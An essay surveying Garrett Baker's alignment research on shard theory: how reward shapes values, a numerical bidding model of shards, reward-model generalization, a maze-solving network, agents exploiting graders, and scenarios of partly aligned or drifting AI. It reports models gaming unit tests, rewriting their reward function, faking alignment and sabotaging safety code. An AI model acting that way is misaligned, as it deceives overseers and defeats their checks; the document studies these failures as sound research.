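# Garrett Baker on shard theory and how training forms values

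## Shard theory and the claim that training does not produce reward maximizers

Shard theory is an account of how values form in a mind that learns from reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, researchers in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), set it out in 2022, first as a theory of human beings. They describe a person's values as a large collection of learned influences on decisions, which they call shards. Each shard is active only in some contexts, and its strength comes from past reward. Pope and Turner expected the same account to hold for artificial neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes some actions more likely and others less. If they are right, an AI system's values depend on the details of its training, and a developer who understood those details could shape the values.

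Garrett Baker, who posts on the discussion site LessWrong as D0TheMath, spent the summer of 2022 in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, under John Wentworth. Baker's curriculum vitae lists independent research from October 2022 and a second period in the programme from January 2024, under Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects the main essays on the theory, including one by Turner and Baker. Baker also had a strategic reason for caring about values. In comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, Baker judged most work on the inner structure of neural networks harmful on balance, because more people would use it to make models powerful than to make them safe. Baker made an exception for work aimed directly at models'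 values, citing the shard theorists' work as an example.

### How a shard forms

A small child with a pouch of juice at first moves almost at random. One movement happens to bring juice to the tongue, and the sugar activates reward circuitry specified by the genome. This crude circuitry responds to sugar and has no access to the child's idea of juice, if the child has one yet.

The next step is credit assignment, the process that determines which computations a reward strengthens. David Udell, who wrote an early overview in the same MATS stream as Baker, suggested a rule simple enough for a primitive part of the brain to follow. In *Shard Theory*, Udell (2022) supposed that credit assignment strengthens whatever the brain was computing over the last thirty seconds and was not computing just before. This rule is imprecise, so it strengthens a stray twitch along with the useful reach of the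 hand. Later rewards do not keep strengthening the twitch, because it does not help bring about the next mouthful. Reaching for a visible pouch does help, so it grows stronger each time.

The strengthened computation now fires whenever a pouch is in view. It also becomes linked to other computations. If crying brings an adult with the pouch, the reward strengthens the crying and the reaching together.

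Meanwhile the child's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear, and so builds a model of the world in which juice is an object with a location. The juice computation comes to use that model, so the thought of a pouch behind a refrigerator door can activate it and send the child to the kitchen. By this stage the shard is about juice as the child understands it, and need not be about the taste or the reward circuitry. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, gives an adult example. A friend's smile triggers reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it (telling a joke, deciding to meet), and a shard for friendship forms.

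In the older picture, an agent has one utility function, a consistent ranking of all possible worlds, and always takes the action with the best expected result by that ranking. No brain could store such a ranking, so Udell adapted the idea, describing shards as what a utility function looks like in a limited, trained mind, with each shard standing for one term. If the shards bargained with each other perfectly (Pope and Turner speak of shards making bids), the whole person would come close to maximizing a blend of these terms. Shard theory helps explain how real people fall short of that. For example, someone may avoid bars for weeks and then binge on the first evening inside one, because the sight of drink activates a shard that the others had kept inactive by steering the person away from bars.

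Udell acknowledged a gap in the account. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they age, sometimes years after the event and with no new reward or punishment, and crude credit assignment should not allow this. Udell also thought the research programme would probably not succeed, as most do not.

Critics complained that little in shard theory was new. They said that work on predictive processing and on minds made of several parts already contained most of what was true in it, and that its new terms made that older work harder to find. This complaint is more about credit and scholarship than about whether the theory is true, and CHAI's summary itself presents the theory as starting from predictive processing and reinforcement learning.

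### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reward changes a system during training, but that the trained system mostly will not pursue reward. Textbooks commonly describe a reinforcement learner as an agent whose job is to maximize reward, which Turner argued confuses reward's effect during training with the trained system's goal.

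The simplest policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms to which Turner later restricted the essay, show the mechanics. A network takes in a situation $s$ and assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. After the network has acted, the training program computes a reward $R$ and changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

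Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The reward sets how far the parameters move in that direction. The network does not receive the reward as an input, and the formula does not require the network to represent it. Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compared the process to breeding dogs. If you breed only the dogs that sit when asked, you eventually get dogs that sit on command, even though no dog was ever given a treat for sitting.

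Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and the path between them when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens computations about those things. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does and could press it itself. Doing so would train it to press the button and leave the trash where it is, so a robot that steers towards clean rooms has a reason not to. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. The robot is not a reward optimizer by this definition, and Turner thinks most people aren't either, because they stay away from hard drugs despite knowing that the drugs would flood their reward circuitry.

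Some theorems seem to contradict this claim. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table with a value for every state of the world and repeatedly passes the value of good states back to the states that lead to them. After enough rounds, a large reward anywhere governs what the agent does in its current state, and the agent provably ends up with the best policy. Turner replies that a person who learned this way would be forced to cross the world to take cocaine. The proofs require the learner to take every state and action into account, but a real agent that tried every action once would soon die.

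A more common objection is that training selects for whatever earns high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose reward comes exactly when the agent reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then agents that seek reward, the goal, or red things all do equally well. Ringer illustrates this with an experiment in the video game CoinRun, in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran right.

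This answer is weaker when training covers many kinds of task. If an agent learns mazes, sonnets and bookkeeping, few things will accompany reward in all three, and Turner conceded that every task might then reinforce thinking about reward itself. The answer also depends on the algorithm. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) records an objection by the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. That seems right at least for programs that plan by searching ahead for the highest predicted reward, since they represent reward and use it to choose actions.

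### Baker's general version

Baker saw the same mistake well outside machine learning. Replying on the Alignment Forum to a criticism of how people reason about gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks), Baker described a three-step habit of thought. An observer looks at the small changes a system undergoes, infers a function that would produce them, then finds an optimum of that function and assumes the system is at or near it.

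Evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, but evolution does not "try" to maximize reproductive fitness, and people use contraception. Baker also discusses firms. An economy rewards companies for making a profit, but this does not mean that every company that could be profitable exists. Someone has to be able to build it through steps that are each profitable, or find a rich person or lender to cover the losses, and rich people and lenders are not perfect profit-seekers either. The mismatch is greater inside a firm, where some departments may maximize profit but most have developed around local incentives of money and status. Baker also wrote that politicians do not only maximize their chance of winning, which allows that they care about winning.

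Each of the three steps can fail independently. The small changes may not come from any single function. If three strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a population can cycle through them forever, improving locally with every change but never reaching a maximum. Many functions may also fit the same changes, as happened in CoinRun. Even if the function is right, the system may be stuck far from the best point, just as an economy may lack a firm because nobody could afford to start it.

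Still, the inference often works. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately, and anyone who reasoned from "selection for speed in water" to a streamlined body would have been right about both. Selection was strong and lasted millions of years, useful changes could come in small steps, and the properties of water stayed the same. Competitive trades are a weaker case, in which a firm that sells below cost year after year goes bankrupt. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such arrangements as two nested processes, in which a slow outer test of what really counts, such as death or bankruptcy, constrains a fast inner learner that may be pursuing something else. So we can safely say that surviving firms more or less cover their costs, but not that their accounts departments maximize profit. The outer test is weaker still for politicians, because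 elections are years apart and depend on much that no candidate controls. Politicians therefore have plenty of room to act from conviction, vanity or loyalty to friends.

Contraception shows that even strong selection over a long time does not guarantee that people will maximize reproduction, because their surroundings changed faster than their genes could follow. AI training may similarly apply enormous pressure. From that pressure one can predict good scores on tasks like the training tasks, but the pressure alone is not enough to predict what the system will do when getting a high score differs from doing the task.

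Baker added that experience usually keeps people sensible about this, and that nobody who has worked in a company believes all of it maximizes profit. People have less experience with the economy as a whole, or with gradient descent, to correct them, so their theorizing gets wilder. The comment makes a series of assertions without giving evidence for each, so it doesn't establish how far any particular system is from its supposed optimum, but it is a persuasive reason to ask for a mechanism.

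### What reward models learned in 2023

Baker then worked on an experiment about what models learn from a training signal. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, networks that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers can use these judgments to monitor other models or as the reward that trains them. People can check only some of the examples that a reward model learns from, so how it handles the rest matters a good deal.

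The team built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. For each shift, they trained a model on one kind of example and tested it on another. Six categories contain extreme shifts, such as from code to American history or from easy puzzles to hard ones. The other two use test examples designed so that a model relying on the wrong feature will get them wrong.

The models appeared to do very well on the extreme shifts. The team measured "elicitation", a model's accuracy on the new examples divided by the best accuracy achievable by training on those examples directly. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained only on Python problems reached 87% on history questions. This could suggest that training had taught it to judge whether a response follows instructions.

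The results on the traps were evidence against this. One set offered the responder a hundred dollars, or a free personal trainer, for disobeying the instruction, and the reward models often gave a higher score to the response that took the bribe. These bribes were fictional, so the test does not show a network seeking its own training signal. The models also gave higher scores to common human misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the request was for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour the kind of character found in internet text.

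They also compared the trained model with a simple rule, which was to choose the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one the original language model predicts better. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples and was correct on only 66%. How well the rule worked on the training examples only weakly predicted how much the model's later mistakes matched the rule's (a correlation of 0.2), which counts against the explanation that the model learned the rule because it worked in training. Based on what they called weak evidence, the team preferred the explanation that further training more easily picks up features that were common in the original model's training text. That would fit shard theory well, since credit assignment can only strengthen what is already there.

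Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the traps. The team kept 15 of the hardest shifts as a benchmark and tried seven methods on it. The best method was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15. The models were modest by later standards and only judged text, without writing any, so the exact figures are out of date. Here too, an observer who inferred from the training signal that the model judged instruction-following would have been wrong.

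### Later evidence on reward-seeking

By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning were cheating on tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became known for gaming unit tests, the automatic checks of whether a program works. Olli Järviniemi, reviewing Turner's essay on LessWrong, called this a real-life example of reward-seeking, but agreed with Turner that no one should assume such behaviour by definition.

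How much it counts against Turner depends on the model's goal. A model that writes a program containing only the expected answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests. This is equally compatible with a drive for reward and a learned habit of making tests pass, much as running right was compatible with several aims in CoinRun. Tampering with the reward itself would be stronger evidence of a drive for reward. In 2024 Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded simple cheats at first, such as flattering the user, and more elaborate ones later. In the final task, the model could rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in fewer than one trial in 500. This low rate only partly supports Turner, because the model still did it occasionally without having been trained on that step.

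An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 reveals more about the mechanism. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on real coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable, the model kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

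This supports Turner's account of what reward does, since much the same cheating earned reward in both cases, but what the model became depended on the context in which it cheated. It fits less well with the forecast that reward will stay a minor motive. Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has read about reward, scores and cheating before reinforcement begins. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a language model would make a difference, but did not analyse how. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* starts from the expectation that reinforcement may well instil motives concerned with reward. Its proposal, so far only a design, is to influence which of these motives is most prominent when reinforcement begins, so that any cheating the training rewards strengthens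 a fairly harmless one.

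## How shards would choose actions

If reward leaves an agent with many shards, several will often be active together and favour different actions. Pope and Turner wrote that shards bid for actions, but did not say how large a bid is or how bids combine. In *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, Baker called this a "dreadful problem", because without numbers any explanation drawn from shard theory is hard to disprove. Whether someone on a diet eats a doughnut or walks past it, the choice can be explained by saying that the shard favouring it was stronger. To address this, Baker proposed a small model in which each bid has a size.

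### Putting numbers on bids

The model has two shards. Fatman bids for actions that should lead to doughnuts, and Littleboy bids for actions that should keep the agent thin. The size of a bid depends on the context, here what the agent believes is in its room and the rooms next to it.

| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
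| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

When several contexts hold at once, each shard's bids have to be combined, and Baker considered both adding and multiplying them. Baker did not work through a full case, but the table has the numbers needed for one. Suppose the room contains a doughnut and a mirror, and another doughnut is next door. Adding gives Fatman 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 and Littleboy 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. Multiplying gives Fatman 50 and Littleboy 10. Fatman is ahead either way, but if the agent follows each shard with probability proportional to its combined bid, it follows Fatman 57% of the time under adding and 83% under multiplying.

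The rule can also change which shard is ahead. If there is a mirror in the room and doughnuts in two adjacent rooms, adding favours Littleboy by 12 to 11, while multiplying favours Fatman by 25 to 10. Someone who watched the agent in enough rooms like this could tell which rule it followed, but only if the second doughnut counts in full. If it doesn't count at all, Littleboy is ahead under both rules.

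Baker left that question open, guessing that each extra doughnut adds less than the one before and wondering whether a doughnut next door still adds 5 when there is already one in the room, but had no formula for either. Baker expected it to be easier to start with experiments and derive the answer from first principles later. In neural networks, there is some reason to expect influences to multiply. A typical policy network scores each action and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so influences that add to a score multiply the odds.

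The table also leaves out any dealings between shards. Baker thought shards might have access to each other's plans, and perhaps to ways of committing themselves. Baker was sure this happens in people but doubted that current reinforcement learning agents were advanced enough for it. Where it happens, a shard's bid would depend on the other shards' plans as well as the room.

To produce such shards, Baker proposed a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent can move left, right, up or down. Each square randomly starts with a doughnut, a mirror or nothing, and the agent can eat a doughnut on its own square. Eating gives a reward of +1 immediately and −10 several steps later, so the best policy is never to eat. But the agent is doing something else when the penalty arrives, so crude credit assignment could still strengthen Fatman. A further +0.5 for avoiding a room with a doughnut would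 help a shard like Littleboy to form, and imitates the small pleasure people take in abstaining. Baker admitted to having limited knowledge of reinforcement learning, and would have preferred a reward function that reliably produced a chosen set of shards, so that experimenters could study how the bids combine and change.

### Baker's test

A commenter could not see what the post accomplished, and asked what facts about reinforcement learning agents shard theory predicts. Baker answered with the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. An observer might propose one shard for going to the cheese and another for going to the upper-right corner, with distance from the cheese as the context. This account fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids accurately predicts the agent's actions. It also fails if the function does not compress the observations, for instance if it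 just lists the agent's move in every situation.

Compression matters most here because, with enough shards and contexts, some function will fit any record of behaviour. A fit is therefore informative only if the function is much shorter than the record. Baker set no threshold for accuracy or length. A failure would also count only against the particular shards proposed, and a defender could always add another shard.

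The commenter then asked what stops someone from explaining any behaviour by saying that a shard bid for it, and whether the answer was that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted, like standard expected utility maximizers. Baker replied, "Basically, yes." That assumption would rule out some explanations, since a farsighted doughnut shard would not bid for a step away from every doughnut. It is also stronger than what Pope and Turner assumed in their founding essay, where they estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

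### The maze network

Langosco's group had trained agents very much like the one in Baker's example. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of them closely. Turner supervised the project, and the team thanked Baker for helpful conversations. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input. In training, it received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

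The team ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese is outside the training region, and the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a "decision square". The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Its predictions were right 82.4% of the time on mazes not used to fit it. The greater each distance was, the less likely the network was to go for the cheese.

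By Baker's standard this is a fair start. The regression summarizes thousands of choices with four fitted numbers and makes over a third fewer errors than the constant guess, though it still mispredicts more than one choice in six. In a logistic regression, each distance multiplies the odds of going for the cheese, so Baker's multiplying rule is built in and the fit cannot show whether an adding rule would work as well. The fit also recovers only the ratio of the cheese bid to the corner bid, not the size of either.

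The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the others lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. The straight-line distance from the decision square is the more interesting result for shard theory. If an agent had one fixed goal and valued cheese less the longer it took to reach, only the number of steps would affect its choice. This network seemed to respond to nearby cheese even when walls made the route long, as if the cheese's nearness triggered the response. Mini and colleagues were more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region, and the effect disappeared in three and reversed in one.

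Those 13 networks are also relevant to shard theory's larger hope that an agent's values can be predicted from its training. They were meant to differ only in the size of the region, yet the regression coefficients do not rise or fall steadily with that size. This is evidence against that hope, but it is weak because each regression used only about 550 mazes and the team warned against relying on the size of the coefficients.

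Baker had hoped to use the bidding model to locate shards inside a network, and the team looked for the cheese goal inside the maze network. About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of numbers called channels. The team picked out 11 by eye whose high values marked the position of the cheese, then replaced their values with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position. Raising one of the 32,768 values at this layer often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

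Some other interventions fit the idea of bids less well. The team measured how the network's activity differs with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the corner strengthened the pull toward it, but subtracting that pattern did not weaken the pull. If these patterns were simply bids, each should have worked in both directions. Subtracting the cheese pattern usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network detected rather than the strength of any cheese shard.

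One critic on LessWrong predicted that slightly better training would produce an agent that only sought the cheese. If so, the two goals would result from poor training and might tell us little about more capable agents. A defender of the theory expected the mixture of goals to persist even with DreamerV3, a newer algorithm, and would have been very surprised if such an agent reached the cheese in over 99% of test mazes. Baker wanted numbers for disagreements like this because an experiment could settle them.

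### Agents that look for high marks

An agent could also misuse its bids, by treating them as a score and searching all possible plans for the highest. Turner (posting as TurnTrout) and Baker, in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), argued against building agents that work this way. They objected to any agent whose main aim is a high mark from an evaluator, which they called a grader. The grader might be a person, a formula or the agent's own model of what a person would say. Its marks contain mistakes, so for any plan $p$

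$$\text{mark}(p) = \text{value}(p) + \text{error}(p)$$

An agent that picks the plan with the highest score selects for value, but also for overestimates of that value. This is called the optimizer's curse, and the more plans the agent compares, the larger the overestimate it should expect in the plan it picks.

How much harm the curse does depends on the errors. If all plans were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the highest-rated of three plans would be overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. An agent could tolerate errors of that size. The argument only works if some plans make the grader fail completely, and Turner and Baker expected such plans to exist wherever an agent has many options over many steps. Even the five actions in Baker's gridworld allow about 95 trillion plans of twenty steps. In the real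 world, a few of the possible plans would presumably include words or images that lead a human grader to give an absurdly high mark.

Their example is a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy cares about choosing plans that she would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. Eventually he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. In the other version, he cares about working hard and behaving well. The scribbles involve no hard work, so he has no reason to look for them.

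Turner later clarified that he objects to making the grader's mark an agent's main goal, and that agents may still evaluate plans. For example, someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not trying to maximize a fun score. Developers may also use a grader during training to teach an agent to care about the thing itself.

An agent with shards can still fool itself. In Turner and Baker's example, an agent has a shard that responds to diamonds. If it searched all plans for the one that activated this shard most, it would end up making whatever best triggered its idea of a diamond. Turner expected realistic agents not to do this, because they consider only a few plans and because an agent that understands its own thinking would avoid thoughts likely to corrupt its judgment.

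Many commenters doubted that anyone could do without the search. One argued that planning against a score is a useful part of powerful AI systems, that developers will build it in or networks will learn it, and that nobody has a safe substitute. Turner replied that the essay does not reject planning, but admitted having no way to get the benefits of search without the risks. Another commenter suggested training many graders differently and choosing plans they agree on. Turner answered that part of the system would still be trying to trick each grader.

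A third commenter thought that human brains choose plans in more or less this way. Turner strongly disagreed, and guessed that a search for the plan that a person's shards rated highest would end with the person twitching on the floor. Others compared the brain to a generative model, which proposes plausible plans while a second process nudges it towards plans that would work. One critic replied that this, too, is a kind of maximization. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that habit alone would produce plan $x$, and let $U(x)$ be the plan's score. If the agent maximizes its average score minus a penalty for departing from habit (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), it will choose plans with probability

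$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{U(x)}$$

Defenders pointed out that this maximizes over whole distributions, and drawing a plan from the best distribution is very different from searching for the single best plan. A language model that samples an essay praising a company will usually write something sensible, but a search for the highest-scoring essay may return the word "good" repeated hundreds of times.

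Under this formula, habit is enough protection when scores differ only a little, because plans that habit rarely produces stay rare. But if one plan scores 50 points more than the others, the formula multiplies its odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the plan will probably be chosen however strange it is. Plans that fool a grader are the most likely to score that much higher.

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the objection that I find hardest to answer on Turner's terms.

 

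Dai first argued that an agent that searched fully would beat one that did not in economic competition. Turner thought the opposite, because full search wastes effort finding traps and then resisting them. Dai then pointed out that people consider few plans and still fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies. Turner blamed other people who design such ideas to win converts, but Dai answered that many come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts may be more common than the essay had assumed. Dai concluded that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would run into harmful ideas about as often. This argument does not depend on a grader or a search through every plan, so Turner's main replies do not refute it.

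### Whether shard theory is yet a theory

In the overview *Shard Theory*, Udell was confident that researchers could immediately test some of the theory's predictions in reinforcement learning agents, and allowed that some remaining puzzles about human behaviour might falsify it. Roger, commenting on Pope and Turner's account of human values, doubted that shards add much predictive power. The account reminded Roger of the Go program AlphaGo, in which one component represents the situation, another proposes actions and a third learns from reward how good the situation is. Shard theory seems to replace the third component with a set of shards, and Roger did not think this predicts anything different from calling that component a neural network.

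The AI researcher Richard Ngo went further and wrote that shard theory is not a theory, or even a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates a view many machine learning researchers already hold, that neural networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. The maze results do little to counter this, because a set of heuristics could include one for cheese and one for the corner. Turner replied that those researchers expect a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas in shard theory, heuristics interlock and gradually build up intelligence. The maze study examined networks after training, so it could not show whether that happens.

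Ngo thought the most interesting question about shards was how heuristics combine into larger units that pursue goals more and more consistently, an old idea that Marvin Minsky had developed in *Society of Mind*. In Ngo's view, shard theorists were neglecting this question because they were too eager to refute the picture of AI as a maximizer of expected utility. Another commenter liked the theory better but saw the same gap. Early on, a shard is a rule such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", but later shards have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. How a bag of heuristics turns into a rational agent was already a mystery, and the commenter complained that shard theory reproduces it on a smaller scale inside the agent's head.

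Turner answered with a passage from the founding essay about how a child learns to plan. A child who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets nowhere, so learning tends to remove this dithering and favour plans that take several shards into account. This is a reason to expect planning to develop, but not an account of how the planner weighs one shard against another, a question that Baker's choice between adding and multiplying also left open. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap and was trying to write pseudocode for how shards would plan. Turner also explained that the theory had stalled because some readers had said they already knew it all, because Turner had burned out before getting past the introductory material, and because more theory seemed less important while nobody had confirmed that real systems develop several shards. Turner decided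 to look for experimental results instead, and later cited the maze network as evidence that real systems do develop several shards.

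## How partly right values could still end badly

If trained systems develop several shards, care for people could be one of them. Shard theorists saw this as good news, because developers would only need something like human values to influence the AI's decisions and would not have to specify those values exactly. In *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, a short post from January 2023, Baker accepted that this might be easy but argued that it was a reason to worry. The post scored 72 points on LessWrong, where his post on the bidding model had scored 11.

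### Enough care to keep people alive

The argument is about partial alignment, in which an AI cares about some of what humans value, but not all of it or not enough. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If shard theory is right, partial alignment comes almost for free, and only full alignment takes work.
2. A partly aligned AI cares about people enough to keep them around.
3. Most of the things a powerful AI could do to the people it keeps around are bad for them.
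4. So if shard theory is right, there is a serious danger of an S-risk.

An S-risk is a risk of suffering on a very large scale. When a commenter asked whether Baker meant a universe that maximizes suffering, Baker answered that more suffering than flourishing was enough.

The worry that partly right values could end badly was old, but people usually set it aside. They thought that nobody was close to even a partial solution to alignment, and that the insight behind a partial solution would soon lead to a full one. Shard theory undermines both assumptions, because it implies that partial alignment would arrive early. If it arrived by default, developers might have learned little from it.

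Baker gave the example of a superintelligent AI with one shard for preventing deaths, one for making diamonds and one for gaining power. The AI works out that it could make more diamonds and gain more power by cutting off everyone's arms and legs. This would also make people safer, since they would get into fewer fights and couldn't jump off bridges. All three shards favour the plan, and no part of the AI considers whether the people will be happy.

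Baker's example is more convincing than the premise that most possible treatments of people are bad. That premise treats the future as a random draw from everything an AI could do, but an AI's shards would determine what it does. The outcome therefore depends on how the AI's other goals affect the people it protects. In the example, the way to keep people alive with the fewest resources leaves them awake and maimed. An AI trying to save resources might instead keep everyone unconscious, which would be a catastrophe but not an S-risk by Baker's definition, because nobody would be suffering.

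How the AI's care falls short also matters. Suppose it cares about human flourishing, but only weakly. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI using the rest could let people live well and still make almost as many diamonds. If shards can trade, a weak shard might secure such a small concession. But if all the AI wants for people is that they survive, it has no shard that would trade for their flourishing, however strongly it wants them alive. Baker's argument is much stronger in that case.

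A commenter asked whether a random human made all-powerful would also be an S-risk. Baker put the chance at 40%, arguing that power makes people consistently awful and that many are pretty awful already. The estimate fell to about 5% if the person's values first went through something like coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what the person would want after learning more and reflecting for longer. Both numbers are guesses, but a random human starts with a full set of human values, so Baker must have thought that most of the danger came from how a mind handles its values once it has power. In the essay, Baker identifies the hard part of alignment as building a trustworthy process of reflection that other shards cannot make deals to subvert.

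### Objections to the human examples

Baker supported the argument with examples of human care going wrong. Some children will not help a dying parent to die, but will not put the parent ahead of work or leisure either, so they send the parent to a hospice or nursing home that Baker considered torturous or at least bad. Baker also thought that a sense of fairness leads clever people to support rent ceilings, and that a sense of community has made otherwise kind people complicit in genocide.

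One reader thought that most of this harm comes from failing to foresee consequences, so smarter and better-informed people would avoid it. The essay partly answers this with the example of someone who learns that rent ceilings do more harm than good. That person can give up the policy or decide to prefer a world with rent ceilings anyway. People do both, so knowledge reveals the conflict but doesn't determine how they resolve it. Still, Baker concedes a good deal to this reader by dropping from 40% to 5%, at least where humans do the reflecting. The reader also suggested what may be a better example. Many people are comfortable with the suffering of wild animals, and might leave it alone or even spread it to other planets, even if they could end it.

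Another commenter argued that if the worst complaint about an AI is that it opposes euthanasia, humanity has already escaped the real danger. A third asked how people would suffer once an advanced AI had abolished hunger and disease. These objections hold for an AI that shares nearly all human values and gets one question wrong, but not for the AI with three shards. That AI could end hunger, but its only reason to do so would be to prevent deaths.

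A commenter pointed out that Baker's examples (hospices, borders and laws for economic equality) have no obvious better alternatives. Baker agreed that the examples were "terrible" and asked for others, but maintained that doing nothing would have been better in each case. Baker also admitted that only the hospice example really illustrated the main point.

### Settling for obedience

Baker expected some readers to say that an AI does not need to understand human values if it does as it is told. Its owner would give it small tasks, see the results quickly and correct it. Baker thought this was a good aim, but foresaw the criticisms that small, slow tasks may not be enough to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI, and that an obedient AI can still catastrophically misunderstand its instructions.

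Baker mainly doubted whether anyone could make such an AI with existing methods, and asked for a concrete account of its training. Baker thought the likely result was an agent that sometimes asks for guidance but mostly follows shallow moral habits. It would ruin its suit to rescue a drowning child, but it would also refuse to let a suffering child die. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, had raised a different problem. If enough of an AI's shards vote against any plan that works against humans, fewer of its plans will pass as they become more powerful, and the AI may stop being useful.

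### Four ways to lose a good value

In the May 2023 post *Value drift threat models*, Baker imagined a highly capable AI that developers had trained to score well on measures of helpfulness. It had a thousand shards, one of which, by luck, matched human values exactly. Baker argued that people would still not be safe, because the AI's values could change as it learned, reflected or built successors. The post scored only 27 points, but Baker called it "possibly my most important post to-date".

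An AI's care for humans could be lost over a long line of successors. Building tools and thinking about one's own thinking are useful for almost any task, so training strengthens these habits, and an AI that has them may well build a better AI. The new AI has its own thousand shards. Some, such as the drive for power, will reappear because any environment rewards them, but care for humans isn't rewarded in this way. Each successor may have a slightly different idea of what caring for humans means, and once the AIs are powerful enough, nothing outside them will push them back towards it.

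Some simple arithmetic shows how much this difference matters. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of losing any given value. After 20 generations, a value that never returns once lost has survived with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a lost value instead has a 50% chance of reappearing in each later generation, as a drive for power might, the chance of finding it in a given generation settles at about 91%. The result depends heavily on the loss rate staying the same. If each generation halved the risk of losing its values, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, even a value that could not return once lost would have about a 90% chance of surviving forever.

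Baker acknowledged that the AI might notice the change and stop it. But it might also approve. People today see their societies' turn against slavery as moral progress, and an AI might see the loss of its care for humans the same way. Or it might see what was happening and be unable to stop, like an addict trying to quit heroin.

Values can also be left out because they aren't active at the right moment. People care about fun, but those who write moral philosophy have to justify every thought to others, and they often end up describing a world without much fun in it. In Baker's bidding model, the shard for fun makes no bid while they write. When a person makes many unrelated choices, leaving something out rarely matters because later choices can make up for it. Designing a successor is one large choice with lasting effects, and Baker thought that an agent of limited intelligence was virtually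 certain to forget something.

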